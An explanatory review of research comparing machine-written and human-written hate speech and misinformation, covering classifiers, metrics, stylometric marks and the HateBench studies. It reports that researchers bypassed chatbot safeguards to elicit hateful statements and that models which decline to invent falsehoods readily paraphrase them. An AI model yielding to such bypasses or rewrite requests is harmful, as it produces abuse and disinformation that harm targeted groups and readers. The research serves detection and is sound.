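# How machine-written harmful text differs from human-written harmful text, and what this means for detection

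## What is being compared, and how is harmful text detected?

Online platforms, newsrooms and researchers use software to find hate speech, false news, fraud and propaganda in more text than their staff could read. Most of this software learns from examples, and until about 2022 people had written nearly all of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also write harmful text or rewrite what a person wrote. Whether a detector trained on human-written text works on machine-written text, or the reverse, depends on how the two differ.

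*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) includes two versions of the same false story. The first is a human-written conspiracy theory claiming that Barack Obama was spending his retirement preparing a military coup. The second is a rewrite by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that then powered ChatGPT, which was told to use a serious, calm and informative style and leave the content unchanged. The human author calls Obama a traitor and warns, "This is no joke, patriots." In the rewrite, that line becomes, "We emphasize that this matter should be approached seriously, devoid of any trivialization." The rewrite keeps the secret tunnels and the yellow Humvees but drops the anger. It also weakens the claim, since the original flatly asserts the coup but the rewrite calls it a "hypothetical goal". The two texts are a matched pair, meaning a human text and a machine version of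 the same content, but the match is imperfect because the model altered the claim.

### Harm and origin

A text can be harmful or harmless, and either a human or a machine can have written it. These two properties are independent, so every text falls into one of four categories.

| | A person wrote it | A machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | The Obama story as first posted; a forum post full of ethnic slurs | ChatGPT's calm rewrite of the Obama story; a bot's post that "vegans are the worst" |
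| **Harmless** | An accurate newspaper report; a friendly comment | ChatGPT's paraphrase of the accurate report; a machine's profane compliment to an identity group |

A harm classifier is software that classifies text as harmful or harmless, whoever wrote it, while an origin detector identifies machine-written text regardless of content. Combining these two classifications gives four groups, which for news are human-written real, human-written fake, machine-written real and machine-written fake. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) used these groups in their experiments in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*.

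Su, Cardie and Nakov complain that much earlier research treated the two questions as one. Work on "neural fake news" from 2019 onwards mostly trained software to tell machine text from human text, then counted everything machine-written as fake. That was a tolerable approximation while few honest publishers used language models, but it soon stopped being one. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) cites a count in which machine-written articles rose by 342% on misinformation sites and by 79.4% on mainstream news sites between January 2022 and April 2023.

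Some texts don't fit neatly into one category of the table. A journalist may draft an article and have a model polish it, or polish a draft the model wrote, and Su, Cardie and Nakov expect such mixed authorship to be more common than purely human or purely machine writing. Some texts are also hard to classify as harmful or harmless, such as quoted abuse and slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself.

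### Building a harm classifier

Before anyone can label an example, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, a test of hate-speech classifiers on machine-written text, follow the United Nations definition, which covers attacks on people, or demeaning language about them, on the basis of who they are: their religion, ethnicity, gender and so on. Google's Perspective, one of the best-known tools in the field, looks for something wider. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. An insult aimed at a stranger's cooking is toxic and not hateful, so two classifiers can disagree about it without either being wrong. (Perspective is about to disappear. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition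 Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun the many published experiments that relied on it.)

People then label examples. In *HateBench*, two specialists labeled each text and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.846 overall but only 0.610 for text from OPT, an older Meta model. When human judges differ that much, some of a classifier's "errors" are on texts whose correct label is disputed.

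Next, the developer takes a text model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already absorbed the general patterns of a language from a large body of writing, and fine-tunes it, meaning that its training continues on the labelled examples. For fake news, each article comes with a label *y*, which is 1 for fake and 0 for real. The model outputs a probability *p* that the article is fake, and a formula called binary cross-entropy measures the error:

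loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the article is fake, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives *p* = 0.9 and about 2.30 when it gives *p* = 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss; Su, Zhuo and colleagues made ten passes through their data. Developers also hold back some examples to test the result. Su, Cardie and Nakov trained on 60% of their human-written articles, used 20% to check progress and kept the last 20% for the test. The model learns what makes an article fake only from the labels, and any pattern that separates fake articles from real ones will lower the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

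A trained classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software acts. The comment-section plugin described in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* by default rejects any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8. Two studies of the same classifier can therefore report different results just because they use different thresholds. The same score can also mean different things. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, Amazon's cloud service returns a severity score for hate or insults, which measures how strongly a text matches the category, but a confidence score for sensitive information, which measures how certain the model is.

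A developer can build an origin detector by the same steps, using the labels "machine" and "human" in place of "fake" and "real". Some origin detectors instead rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model, on the theory that machine text is more predictable than human text. Origin detectors also have serious limits, and even a perfect one would not show whether a text is harmful.

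A platform can also skip the training and prompt a general language model to judge the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model made for this purpose, explains that a conventional classifier never sees the written policy behind its labels and has to infer the rules from examples. A prompted model is given the policy itself, so a platform can change the rules by editing a document. The prompted model is slower and costs more to run, and OpenAI concedes in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. In a test on 16 collections of true and false claims in *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a classifier built on the text model DeBERTa averaged 80.2% accuracy when its training and test data resembled each other, against 58.8% for Meta's Llama 3 with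 a prompt. Models newer than Llama 3, which dates from 2024, may well have narrowed that gap. Prompting also has the advantage that the model can't pick up accidental patterns from a labelled training set, because it isn't trained on one.

### Scoring a classifier

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 100 are hateful and 900 are harmless. A classifier flags 70 of the hateful comments and 90 of the harmless ones.

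| Measure | What it gives | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hateful comments that the classifier flags | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are correct | 70 / 160 = 44% |
| Accuracy | Share of all comments that it gets right | 880 / 1,000 = 88% |

The F1 score for a class is twice the product of its precision and recall, divided by their sum. It is 0.54 for the hateful class. For the harmless class, where precision is 810 out of 840 and recall is 810 out of 900, it is 0.93. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.73. Researchers prefer it to accuracy because accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when harmful text is rare. Software that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on these comments, better than the working classifier, but its macro F1 would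 be only 0.47.

Precision and macro F1 also depend on the proportion of comments that are hateful. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 comments were hateful and the classifier kept its recall of 70% and its false-positive rate of 10%. Precision would rise to 88% and macro F1 to 0.80. In the *HateBench* test set, 46% of the texts are hateful, far more than an ordinary platform would see, so its precision figures would not hold there. Chen and Shu report a "success rate", which is recall, and their machine-written collection contains no true stories, so a detector that called every text false would get a perfect score.

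### Distribution shift and shortcuts

Testing a classifier on held-back examples shows how it performs on text similar to its training data. The text it is used on later differs, with new topics, new slang, and a different share of machine writing. A difference between the training texts and the texts in use is called a distribution shift. Su, Cardie and Nakov point out that people who deploy a fake-news classifier usually do not know how much of the incoming news is machine-written, and that this share changes as models change.

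How much damage a shift does depends on what the classifier learned. If the training set fills only two cells of the table, human-written real news and machine-written fake news, then "fake" and "machine-written" pick out the same articles. A classifier can reach as low a loss by recognising only machine style as by learning something about falsehood, and style is much easier to learn. Machine style is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text harmful. The classifier does very well on held-back articles from the same two cells. But when a newspaper uses ChatGPT to tidy up accurate reports, the classifier flags those reports while letting human-written lies through. Su, Cardie and Nakov observed this failure, in which a classifier meant to detect harm detects origin instead.

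Detectors can also rely on shortcuts that have nothing to do with whether a machine wrote the text. Wan and colleagues list sentiment, style, topic and perplexity as features that can separate true from false items in a particular collection even though they are unrelated to truth. To test for a shortcut, they train a detector on data in which, for example, most false items sound negative and most true ones sound positive. They then test it on data with the pairing reversed and compare it with a detector trained on a random sample of the same size. If the detector relied on content, the reversal should make little difference.

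### Where the machine text comes from

"Machine-written" covers several kinds of text, and a result for one may not hold for another. The simplest method is to ask a model to make up a falsehood from scratch, but safety training makes models decline harmful requests or soften their answers. When Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT 100 times for a piece of misinformation, it complied 5% of the time, and 9% when they also specified a subject and a type. The text it does produce can be odd. One article claims that muffins cure all diseases and cites a "Dr. Carb Lover". A detector that catches text this close to parody may do worse on a lie that somebody wants people to believe.

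Requests to paraphrase or rewrite an existing false passage succeeded every time, probably because they contain no alarming words. In these cases a person supplied the falsehood and the machine supplied only the wording, so the two versions can be compared as a matched pair. If a detector treats them differently, the subject can hardly be the reason. Chen and Shu rewrote only false items, whereas Wan and colleagues rewrote both true and false items with Llama 3 so that a detector could not use machine style to tell which were false.

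Su, Zhuo and colleagues used a method somewhere between these two. They gave ChatGPT the headline and summary of a human-written false story, such as one about Kim Kardashian and Kanye West installing a panic room, and had it make up the article. They then measured how closely the collection of articles resembled human-written fake news using MAUVE, a statistic on which a higher percentage means a closer resemblance. The score was 72.5% for political stories, but 3.1% when they simply asked the same model to generate a fake news article with a title. Findings about ChatGPT's fake news may therefore apply only to the prompt used to produce it.

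Researchers studying hate speech often bypass models' safety training, which changes the sample a great deal. For *HateBench*, Shen and colleagues prompted six models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups. With the safeguards in place, 340 of 3,672 outputs were hateful, about 9%. With prompts that bypassed the safeguards, 3,301 of 7,344 were, about 45%. They left out 3,178 refusals. Nine in ten of the hateful texts therefore come from models whose safeguards had been bypassed, which ordinary users seldom encounter, though a determined abuser might well seek them out.

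Researchers also generate text to train detectors, but this synthetic text is poorly suited to testing how well they detect real abuse. *PersonaHate* (2026) has models write hate speech as invented personas, but uses that text only for training. It tests on human-written collections because they preserve the social context and norms of real platforms. Published experiments also don't cover everything abusers can now do. A survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describes falsehoods tailored to a reader's ideology or emotional state and translated for local audiences, unlike a plain paraphrase of an old news story.

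Text collected in the wild comes closest to what a monitor faces. Shen and colleagues recall GPT-4chan, a model trained on text from a notoriously racist message board. Bots running it put 15,000 posts on the board in a single day, about a tenth of everything posted there. The model had learned from the abuse itself, so nobody had to bypass any safeguards. The source of those posts was known, but with most text found online, a researcher can label the harm by reading it and has no comparable way to establish who or what wrote it.

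## What marks do language models leave in their writing?

When there is no record of who wrote a text, its style may still hold clues. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, counts features such as pronouns, clause types and repeated words. Researchers have mostly used it to study ordinary essays, news and reviews written by language models, rather than abuse or lies. Their results therefore describe a general machine style, which a harm classifier may use as a shortcut.

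### Grammar and word choice

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model continuations of the same texts. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which ranged from academic papers and news to fiction and film scripts. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The second passage served as the human comparison. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers dropped every text on which any model refused or failed, which left 8,290. They then used software to count 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

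GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, and about half as many passives that leave out who acted. This makes its prose dense and noun-heavy, even in genres that call for a looser style. ChatGPT's rewrite of the Obama story has the same style, as in the phrase "devoid of any trivialization".

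Word choice differed just as much. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Certain obscenities were over 100 times rarer in text from the chatbot-style models than in human text. Synthetic abuse also has a narrow range of insults. Reinhart and colleagues had a classifier use only the 66 features to identify whether each passage came from the human author or one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. It mistook only 4.2% of the machine passages for human and 9.8% of the human passages for machine, and most of its other errors confused two sizes of the same model.

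A neural network can learn features of style, so a researcher doesn't have to choose them by hand. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, trained a network on Reddit comments by five million people. The network turns a writing sample into a vector, a list of numbers. Training moves the vectors of two samples closer together if the same person wrote both, and further apart otherwise. The paired samples came from different times, so subject matter was of little help and the network had to rely on style. The researchers then had Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 write Amazon reviews in the style of real reviewers. Although the network had learned style only from people, its vectors separated the models from the people and from one another. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) similarly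 reports that when six models imitated reviewers, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster.

### Varied within a text, repetitive across texts

Studies of lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is, seem to contradict one another. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) lists seven studies that found machine text less diverse than human text and two that found it more diverse. The apparent contradiction arises partly because "diversity" can refer to one text or to a whole collection.

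Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, looked at single texts. They asked 240 people an essay question from an English exam about whether broad knowledge is better than specialized knowledge, and put the same question 30 times to each of four ChatGPT models. They measured six dimensions of lexical diversity: length, number of different words, variety within short stretches, evenness of word frequencies, how many words share a meaning, and how soon a word recurs. The table gives three of them. "Close repeats" is an index of how often a word recurs within 20 words.

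| Writer | Words per essay | Different words in every 50 | Close repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 people | 273 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The models as a group were more diverse than the human writers on all six dimensions. The two newest, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, differed most from human writing. A classifier that used only the four dimensions unaffected by length correctly labelled 97.2% of 72 held-out essays. The human writers' education and native-speaker status made no measurable difference. However, these results come from a single essay question, and the human writers earned a flat fee and may have hurried.

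Across a whole collection the comparison comes out the other way. For *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had 12 models answer questions from a set of about 15,000 to which people had already written answers. They tracked how the vocabulary grew as they added text, using Heaps' law:

*V*(*n*) = *K* · *n*^*β*

Here *V* is the number of different words among the first *n* words, and *K* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. Ten times as much text contains about five times as many different words if *β* is 0.7, but only about four times as many if *β* is 0.6. The human vocabulary grew much faster than the machine one. The machine answers also overlapped more in their phrasing, scoring 79.6 for diversity against 89.2 for the human answers. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports that people use more different words and phrases than models do.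 The models it covers wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 in its large human collection.

Both results can be true, because a model can repeat few words within each essay and still reuse the same words across a thousand essays. Some of the repetition across essays may come from how the comparison was made. The machine answers were about three times as long as the human ones, so the same amount of machine text covers a third as many questions, which would slow vocabulary growth for any writer. The human answers also came from many authors. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, object to this practice of comparing one model with many people, since nobody would expect one person's vocabulary to match a group's.

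Research from 2026 confirms half of what Kendro and colleagues found, that single texts by current models have a more varied vocabulary than human ones. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 40,000 texts by eight open models with 5,000 human ones, ranging from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories. On average, the vocabulary of the machine texts was two standard deviations more diverse. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on emails, social posts, essays and workplace chat. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human average in every kind of writing. The human texts in *SlopBench* were old and answered different prompts (the emails came from Enron, the tweets from about 2009), so the size of the gap means little.

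The finding that newer models write less like people has no such support. On emails, where text lengths were most comparable, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 107, close to the 102 for human emails, while Grok 4.5 scored 150. Shan and colleagues also found two recent commercial models harder to tell from people than most of the older open ones. Their classifier, which used 14 simple style features, was 78.6% accurate on GPT-5.4 Mini and 82.1% on Gemini-3-Flash, but over 92% on seven of the eight open models. Repeating the 2025 test with the same essay question and newer GPT models would settle the matter, but neither comparison does this.

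### Where the style comes from

One proposed cause is the way models pick words. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule limits which tokens it can choose. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. Under either rule, the model can't choose a token outside the set, even one that would fit well.

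In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much human writing these rules would exclude. They ran human fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and checked whether each token was in the permitted set. About 18% of human choices fell outside it with *k* = 10, and about 8% with *k* = 50 or with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The median human choice ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because people occasionally pick a word ranked far lower. A different rule, which keeps every token above a minimum probability, excluded only about 4% of human choices.

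This test makes sampling a strong candidate to explain why machine text is predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt's figures fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 7.0 on human answers but 2.6 on answers by other models, which means the models' answers were much easier for it to predict. But cutting off unlikely words should narrow vocabulary, and the single machine-written essays had a wider vocabulary than people's, so something else must cause that. Temperature, which controls how random the draw is, has little effect. When Shan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B regenerate 1,000 texts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, a classifier's accuracy at telling them from human texts fell only from 82.2% to 79.5%.

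The evidence that training is a cause is stronger for grammar. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and usually to decline harmful requests. Meta published Llama 3 in both forms, so Reinhart and colleagues could compare them. The base versions used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions used them at very different rates. Model size made little difference. One kind of classifier distinguished base-model text from human text only about 75% of the time, but did much better on the tuned models.

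That comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the tuned models had been through the whole tuning process. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, suspect that caution explains part of the difference. They compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines. Older base models used names, dates and quotations much as journalists do. Newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, used fewer names, dates and measures, and GPT-4o quoted hardly anyone. They interpret this as a side effect of training against factual errors, since a model can avoid getting names wrong by leaving them out. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two sets of models differed in age, training and prompt, as the base models completed a text while the newer ones were instructed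 to write as a professional journalist.

The evidence suggests that formal prompts don't fully explain why models sound formal. Reinhart and colleagues supplied 500 words of the target register, including casual speech, and the tuned models still wrote their noun-heavy prose. Prompts do matter, as Su, Zhuo and colleagues' experiments with ChatGPT's fake news showed. But these studies didn't include an experiment that changed only the register of the prompt and measured the marks each time.

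Researchers also tend to send a model the same prompt repeatedly, which could make it look more repetitive than it is. To measure this, Roongta and colleagues collected up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks. Their score for repeated openings implies that, on an average task, about 92% of Mistral Large's answers began with the same five words, compared with about 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Removing greetings such as "Hi Carol" barely changed Mistral's score, so they explain little of its repetition. Nobody asked a person to write the same email ten times, so there is no human rate for comparison. Reusing a prompt can't be the whole cause of repetition, because Schaffelder and Gatt's models answered thousands of different questions, yet their vocabulary grew slowly.

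### Marks of deliberate falsehood

The features described so far appear in both honest and dishonest machine text. To find what a request to deceive adds, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and topic the same and changed only the request. Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, wrote about elections, public services, health, finance and education. For each model and topic, the study compared 18 to 20 neutral texts with 27 to 34 written in response to a request for misinformation.

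The researchers counted phrases from a fixed list that covered vague quantities ("many residents"), unnamed groups ("local officials") and imprecise dates ("in recent months"). These appeared between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph in the misinformation, depending on the model and topic, and never in the neutral texts. Words in the misinformation also tended to be shorter, by 0.18 to 1.08 letters on average. Kanaan and colleagues suggest that the vague phrases make a text harder to check. Without a name or a date, a reader can't look up what "some experts" have said "in recent months".

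This clean contrast comes from two fairly small models and a list of phrases the researchers drew up. If they picked the phrases after seeing them in the misleading texts, the list would exaggerate the difference. It is also unclear how much of the "misinformation" was false. In the much larger collection generated for the main experiments, two people checked 150 items and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The texts in the phrase count came from a separate run, but if they were similar, the vague phrases are a sign of text written to mislead, not of false claims as such.

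Missing details are weak evidence of deceit. Gude and colleagues found that newer models leave out names and dates in ordinary news, and one of their example sentences, about a shooting in Newark, cites "officials" without naming any. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that dates are more typical of human text in science writing, and reports that models often remove references when asked to improve a draft. A classifier that treated missing dates as a sign of lying would flag honest text that a model had polished. It would also pass a machine paraphrase that kept the details of a human lie, as the Obama rewrite did.

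Human falsehoods tend to take different forms from those written by language models. Kanaan and colleagues classified by form about 5,000 false or disputed claims that fact-checkers had examined in 2024. Nearly 15% said that a photo or video showed some event, and about 6% attributed a quotation to somebody. Only half a percent reported a made-up announcement from an official body, the form the models mostly used. The researchers' selection may have strengthened the contrast, because they kept only texts that GPT-4o-mini rated as credible and likely to spread. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of texts that told the reader to do something.

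### How stable are the marks?

Lists of telltale words go out of date. GPT-4o used "tapestry" unusually often in 2024, but in *SlopBench* the typical 2026 model used "tapestry" and "delve" no more than people did. Some of that change may come from comparing emails with fiction. The em dash has lasted better as a sign of machine writing. The 18 models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human collections had almost none, though old emails and tweets may have few for typographic reasons.

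Rudnicka and Juzek tracked the change more directly by giving six newer models the same prompts that another team had given six models in 2024. In essays about health misinformation, the older models favoured words such as "individuals", "sources" and "professionals", while the newer ones favoured "because", "truth" and "real". The newer models also differed greatly from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions such as "don't" per million words, and GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. A detector that associates formal, contraction-free prose with machines would do badly on Haiku's text.

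The marks can weaken abruptly even within one model family. The classifier that Shan and colleagues built was 98.8% accurate on text from OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS 20B, but only 79.5% on text from GPT-OSS 120B. Of their 14 features, only lexical diversity and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text's words are distributed, remained important across most models and kinds of writing. The usefulness of the others depended heavily on the model and the kind of writing. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers also became much less accurate on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, and those trained on base-model text did no better than chance.

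Models leave different marks when they edit human text than when they write from scratch. Shan and colleagues had three models revise 1,000 human texts, with instructions ranging from correcting grammar to paraphrasing. Lexical diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell, whereas both are high in fully generated text. Their style features separated generated text from human text with an AUC of 0.97, but edited text from human text with only 0.80. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A neural network trained to recognize machine editing reached 0.97 on the edited texts, so editing leaves traces that the style features don't fully capture.

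It is less clear what those traces are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when people asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Shan and colleagues found that editing greatly reduced the share of content words, which include adjectives. The studies used different texts and instructions, and it is hard to say which result is more typical. The effects of editing matter for harmful text because, as Chen and Shu's experiments showed, a model that declines to invent a falsehood will readily rewrite one.

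Nearly all the results here are for English only, but *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) also covers Czech. In both languages, a higher temperature left lexical diversity the same or raised it, except for DeepSeek in Czech. Several Anthropic models came close to human levels.

Text length affects all of these measurements. The simplest measure of lexical diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. Rudnicka and Juzek found that GPT-3.5 scored among the highest on it, mainly because its answers were short. *SlopBench* used a measure that is less sensitive to length but needs at least 20 tokens, which rules out many tweets and chat messages.

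A tweet also has less room for a mark to appear. If a model uses some construction five times per 1,000 words, a 600-word article will contain it about three times, but only about one in eight 25-word tweets will contain it. Rates measured on a tweet are also noisier. If each word were an independent draw, the random error in a rate would shrink with the square root of the length, so it would be about five times as large for the tweet as for the article. Rivera Soto and colleagues worked with documents of about 128 tokens, roughly the length of a social media post, and got their best results by combining several from the same source. A monitor can likewise pool the posts of one account, as long as the same person or model wrote them all.

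## Do detectors trained on human posts catch machine-written hate?

The studies showing that machine text has a recognizable style did not measure whether that style makes harm classifiers less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested this for hate speech. They ran eight popular classifiers on 7,838 statements about 34 identity groups, which six language models from 2022 and 2023 had written for the study, and on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 39,565 comments by people on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Nearly all the classifiers did better on the machine-written statements, although most had learned from human posts.

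### The HateBench results

Shen and colleagues found 62 classifiers for English hate speech on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They kept the most downloaded ones whose definition of hate matched their own: LFTW, TweetHate, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain. They added Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and two versions of the open-source Detoxify. Detoxify was trained on online comments, mainly from Wikipedia, TweetHate on 13 collections of tweets, HSBERT also on tweets, and BERT-HateXplain on posts from Twitter and Gab. LFTW was trained on examples that people had altered to fool earlier versions of it. The researchers list no training data for Perspective or Moderation, but they note that OpenAI designed Moderation to check text sent to or written by GPT-3.5, so it may not have been trained on human posts alone.

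The table gives each classifier's macro F1 by source of text.

| Source of text | Perspective | Moderation | Detoxify (original) | Detoxify (unbiased) | LFTW | TweetHate | HSBERT | BERT-HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.710 | 0.824 | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.784 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.880 | 0.828 |
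| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.885 | 0.849 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.676 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Human comments | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.543 | 0.660 | 0.742 | 0.548 | 0.558 |

The machine text scores higher than the human comments in 46 of the 48 comparisons. The exceptions are Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT. Across all the machine text, the classifiers caught between 76% and 90% of the hateful statements.

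The scores behind these averages vary widely between target groups. Perspective's F1 on machine text was 0.933 for statements about Christians but 0.667 for statements about gay people. It did better on human comments than on machine text for statements about gay people (0.804 against 0.667), lesbian people (0.836 against 0.675) and bisexual people (0.847 against 0.751). To find out which words most affected a detector's score, Shen and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change. "Gay" had the most influence on Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate, ahead of insults such as "inferior". A classifier that relies on a group's name will tend to flag harmless statements about that group.

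### The drop on GPT-4

Every classifier scored lower on GPT-4's statements than on GPT-3.5's, though TweetHate's score barely changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers are less effective on text from newer models, and they give two reasons. First, 53% of GPT-4's harmless statements contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Moderation flagged one of the profane GPT-4 statements as hate, although it praised women's multitasking. Second, GPT-4's statements were harder to read and had a more varied vocabulary.

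The swearing explanation is convincing, but it concerns false alarms and not missed hate. Perspective was right about 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless statements and only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote 726 harmless statements, so Perspective cleared about 336 of them and wrongly flagged 390. Its macro F1 of 0.621 is then possible only if it caught about 315 of GPT-4's 321 hateful statements:

F1 for hateful text = (2 × 315) / (2 × 315 + 390 + 6) ≈ 0.61

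F1 for harmless text = (2 × 336) / (2 × 336 + 390 + 6) ≈ 0.63

Perspective's recall works out to about 98% on GPT-4's hate and about 94% on GPT-3.5's, so it missed slightly less of GPT-4's. Hate made up a smaller share of GPT-4's statements (31%, against 72% for GPT-3.5), which affects macro F1, but not by much. If Perspective had made errors on GPT-4's statements at the same rates as on GPT-3.5's, its macro F1 would still have been about 0.84.

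We probably can't infer much about newer models from the swearing. To bypass the safeguards, the researchers used prompts that included an instruction to swear constantly, and GPT-4 may have followed it more faithfully, even when the task was to give a compliment. Reinhart and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, chatbot-style models use certain obscenities far less than people do.

Profanity still raises detectors' scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a passage of fiction by Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model, in which a character swears about a live-streamed murder. Detoxify scored it 0.9956 out of 1. The passage is violent as well as profane, so a high score is defensible. But Detoxify gives nearly the same score to a wide range of toxic texts, so a moderator can't use the scores to rank them.

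The vocabulary explanation is weaker. It rests on the ratio of different words to total words, which was 0.123 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. These values must describe whole collections, since a single 50-word statement would have a far higher ratio. The ratio falls as text gets longer, and GPT-3.5's collection was about 1.7 times as long as GPT-4's. Under Heaps' law with *β* at 0.6, that difference in length alone would make GPT-4's ratio 1.24 times GPT-3.5's, close to the measured 1.23 times. GPT-4's vocabulary may therefore have been no richer than GPT-3.5's.

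### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study, first rerunning the classifiers on the original machine texts and human comments. Every classifier again did worse on GPT-4 text than on GPT-3.5 text, and the classifiers again scored higher on machine text than on human comments in 46 of 48 comparisons. But scores on the human comments were lower than before. Perspective's fell from 0.679 to 0.484 and TweetHate's from 0.742 to 0.663.

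That fall may not mean anything, because the two studies report different measures. The original figures are macro F1, but the precision and recall in Becker and colleagues' replication show that its F1 covers only the hateful class. F1 for one class rises with that class's share of the texts. The change of measure explains why Perspective seemed to improve on GPT-3.5, from 0.878 to 0.933. The hateful-class F1 calculated from the original counts is about 0.93 on GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on GPT-4, which matches the replication's 0.933 and 0.613.

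Thresholds also differed. Becker and colleagues set each one to maximize F1, apparently on the machine texts, which would bias the comparison against the human comments. With these thresholds, every classifier except BERT-HateXplain wrongly flagged many harmless statements about gay people. The problem disappeared when they returned to the original results.

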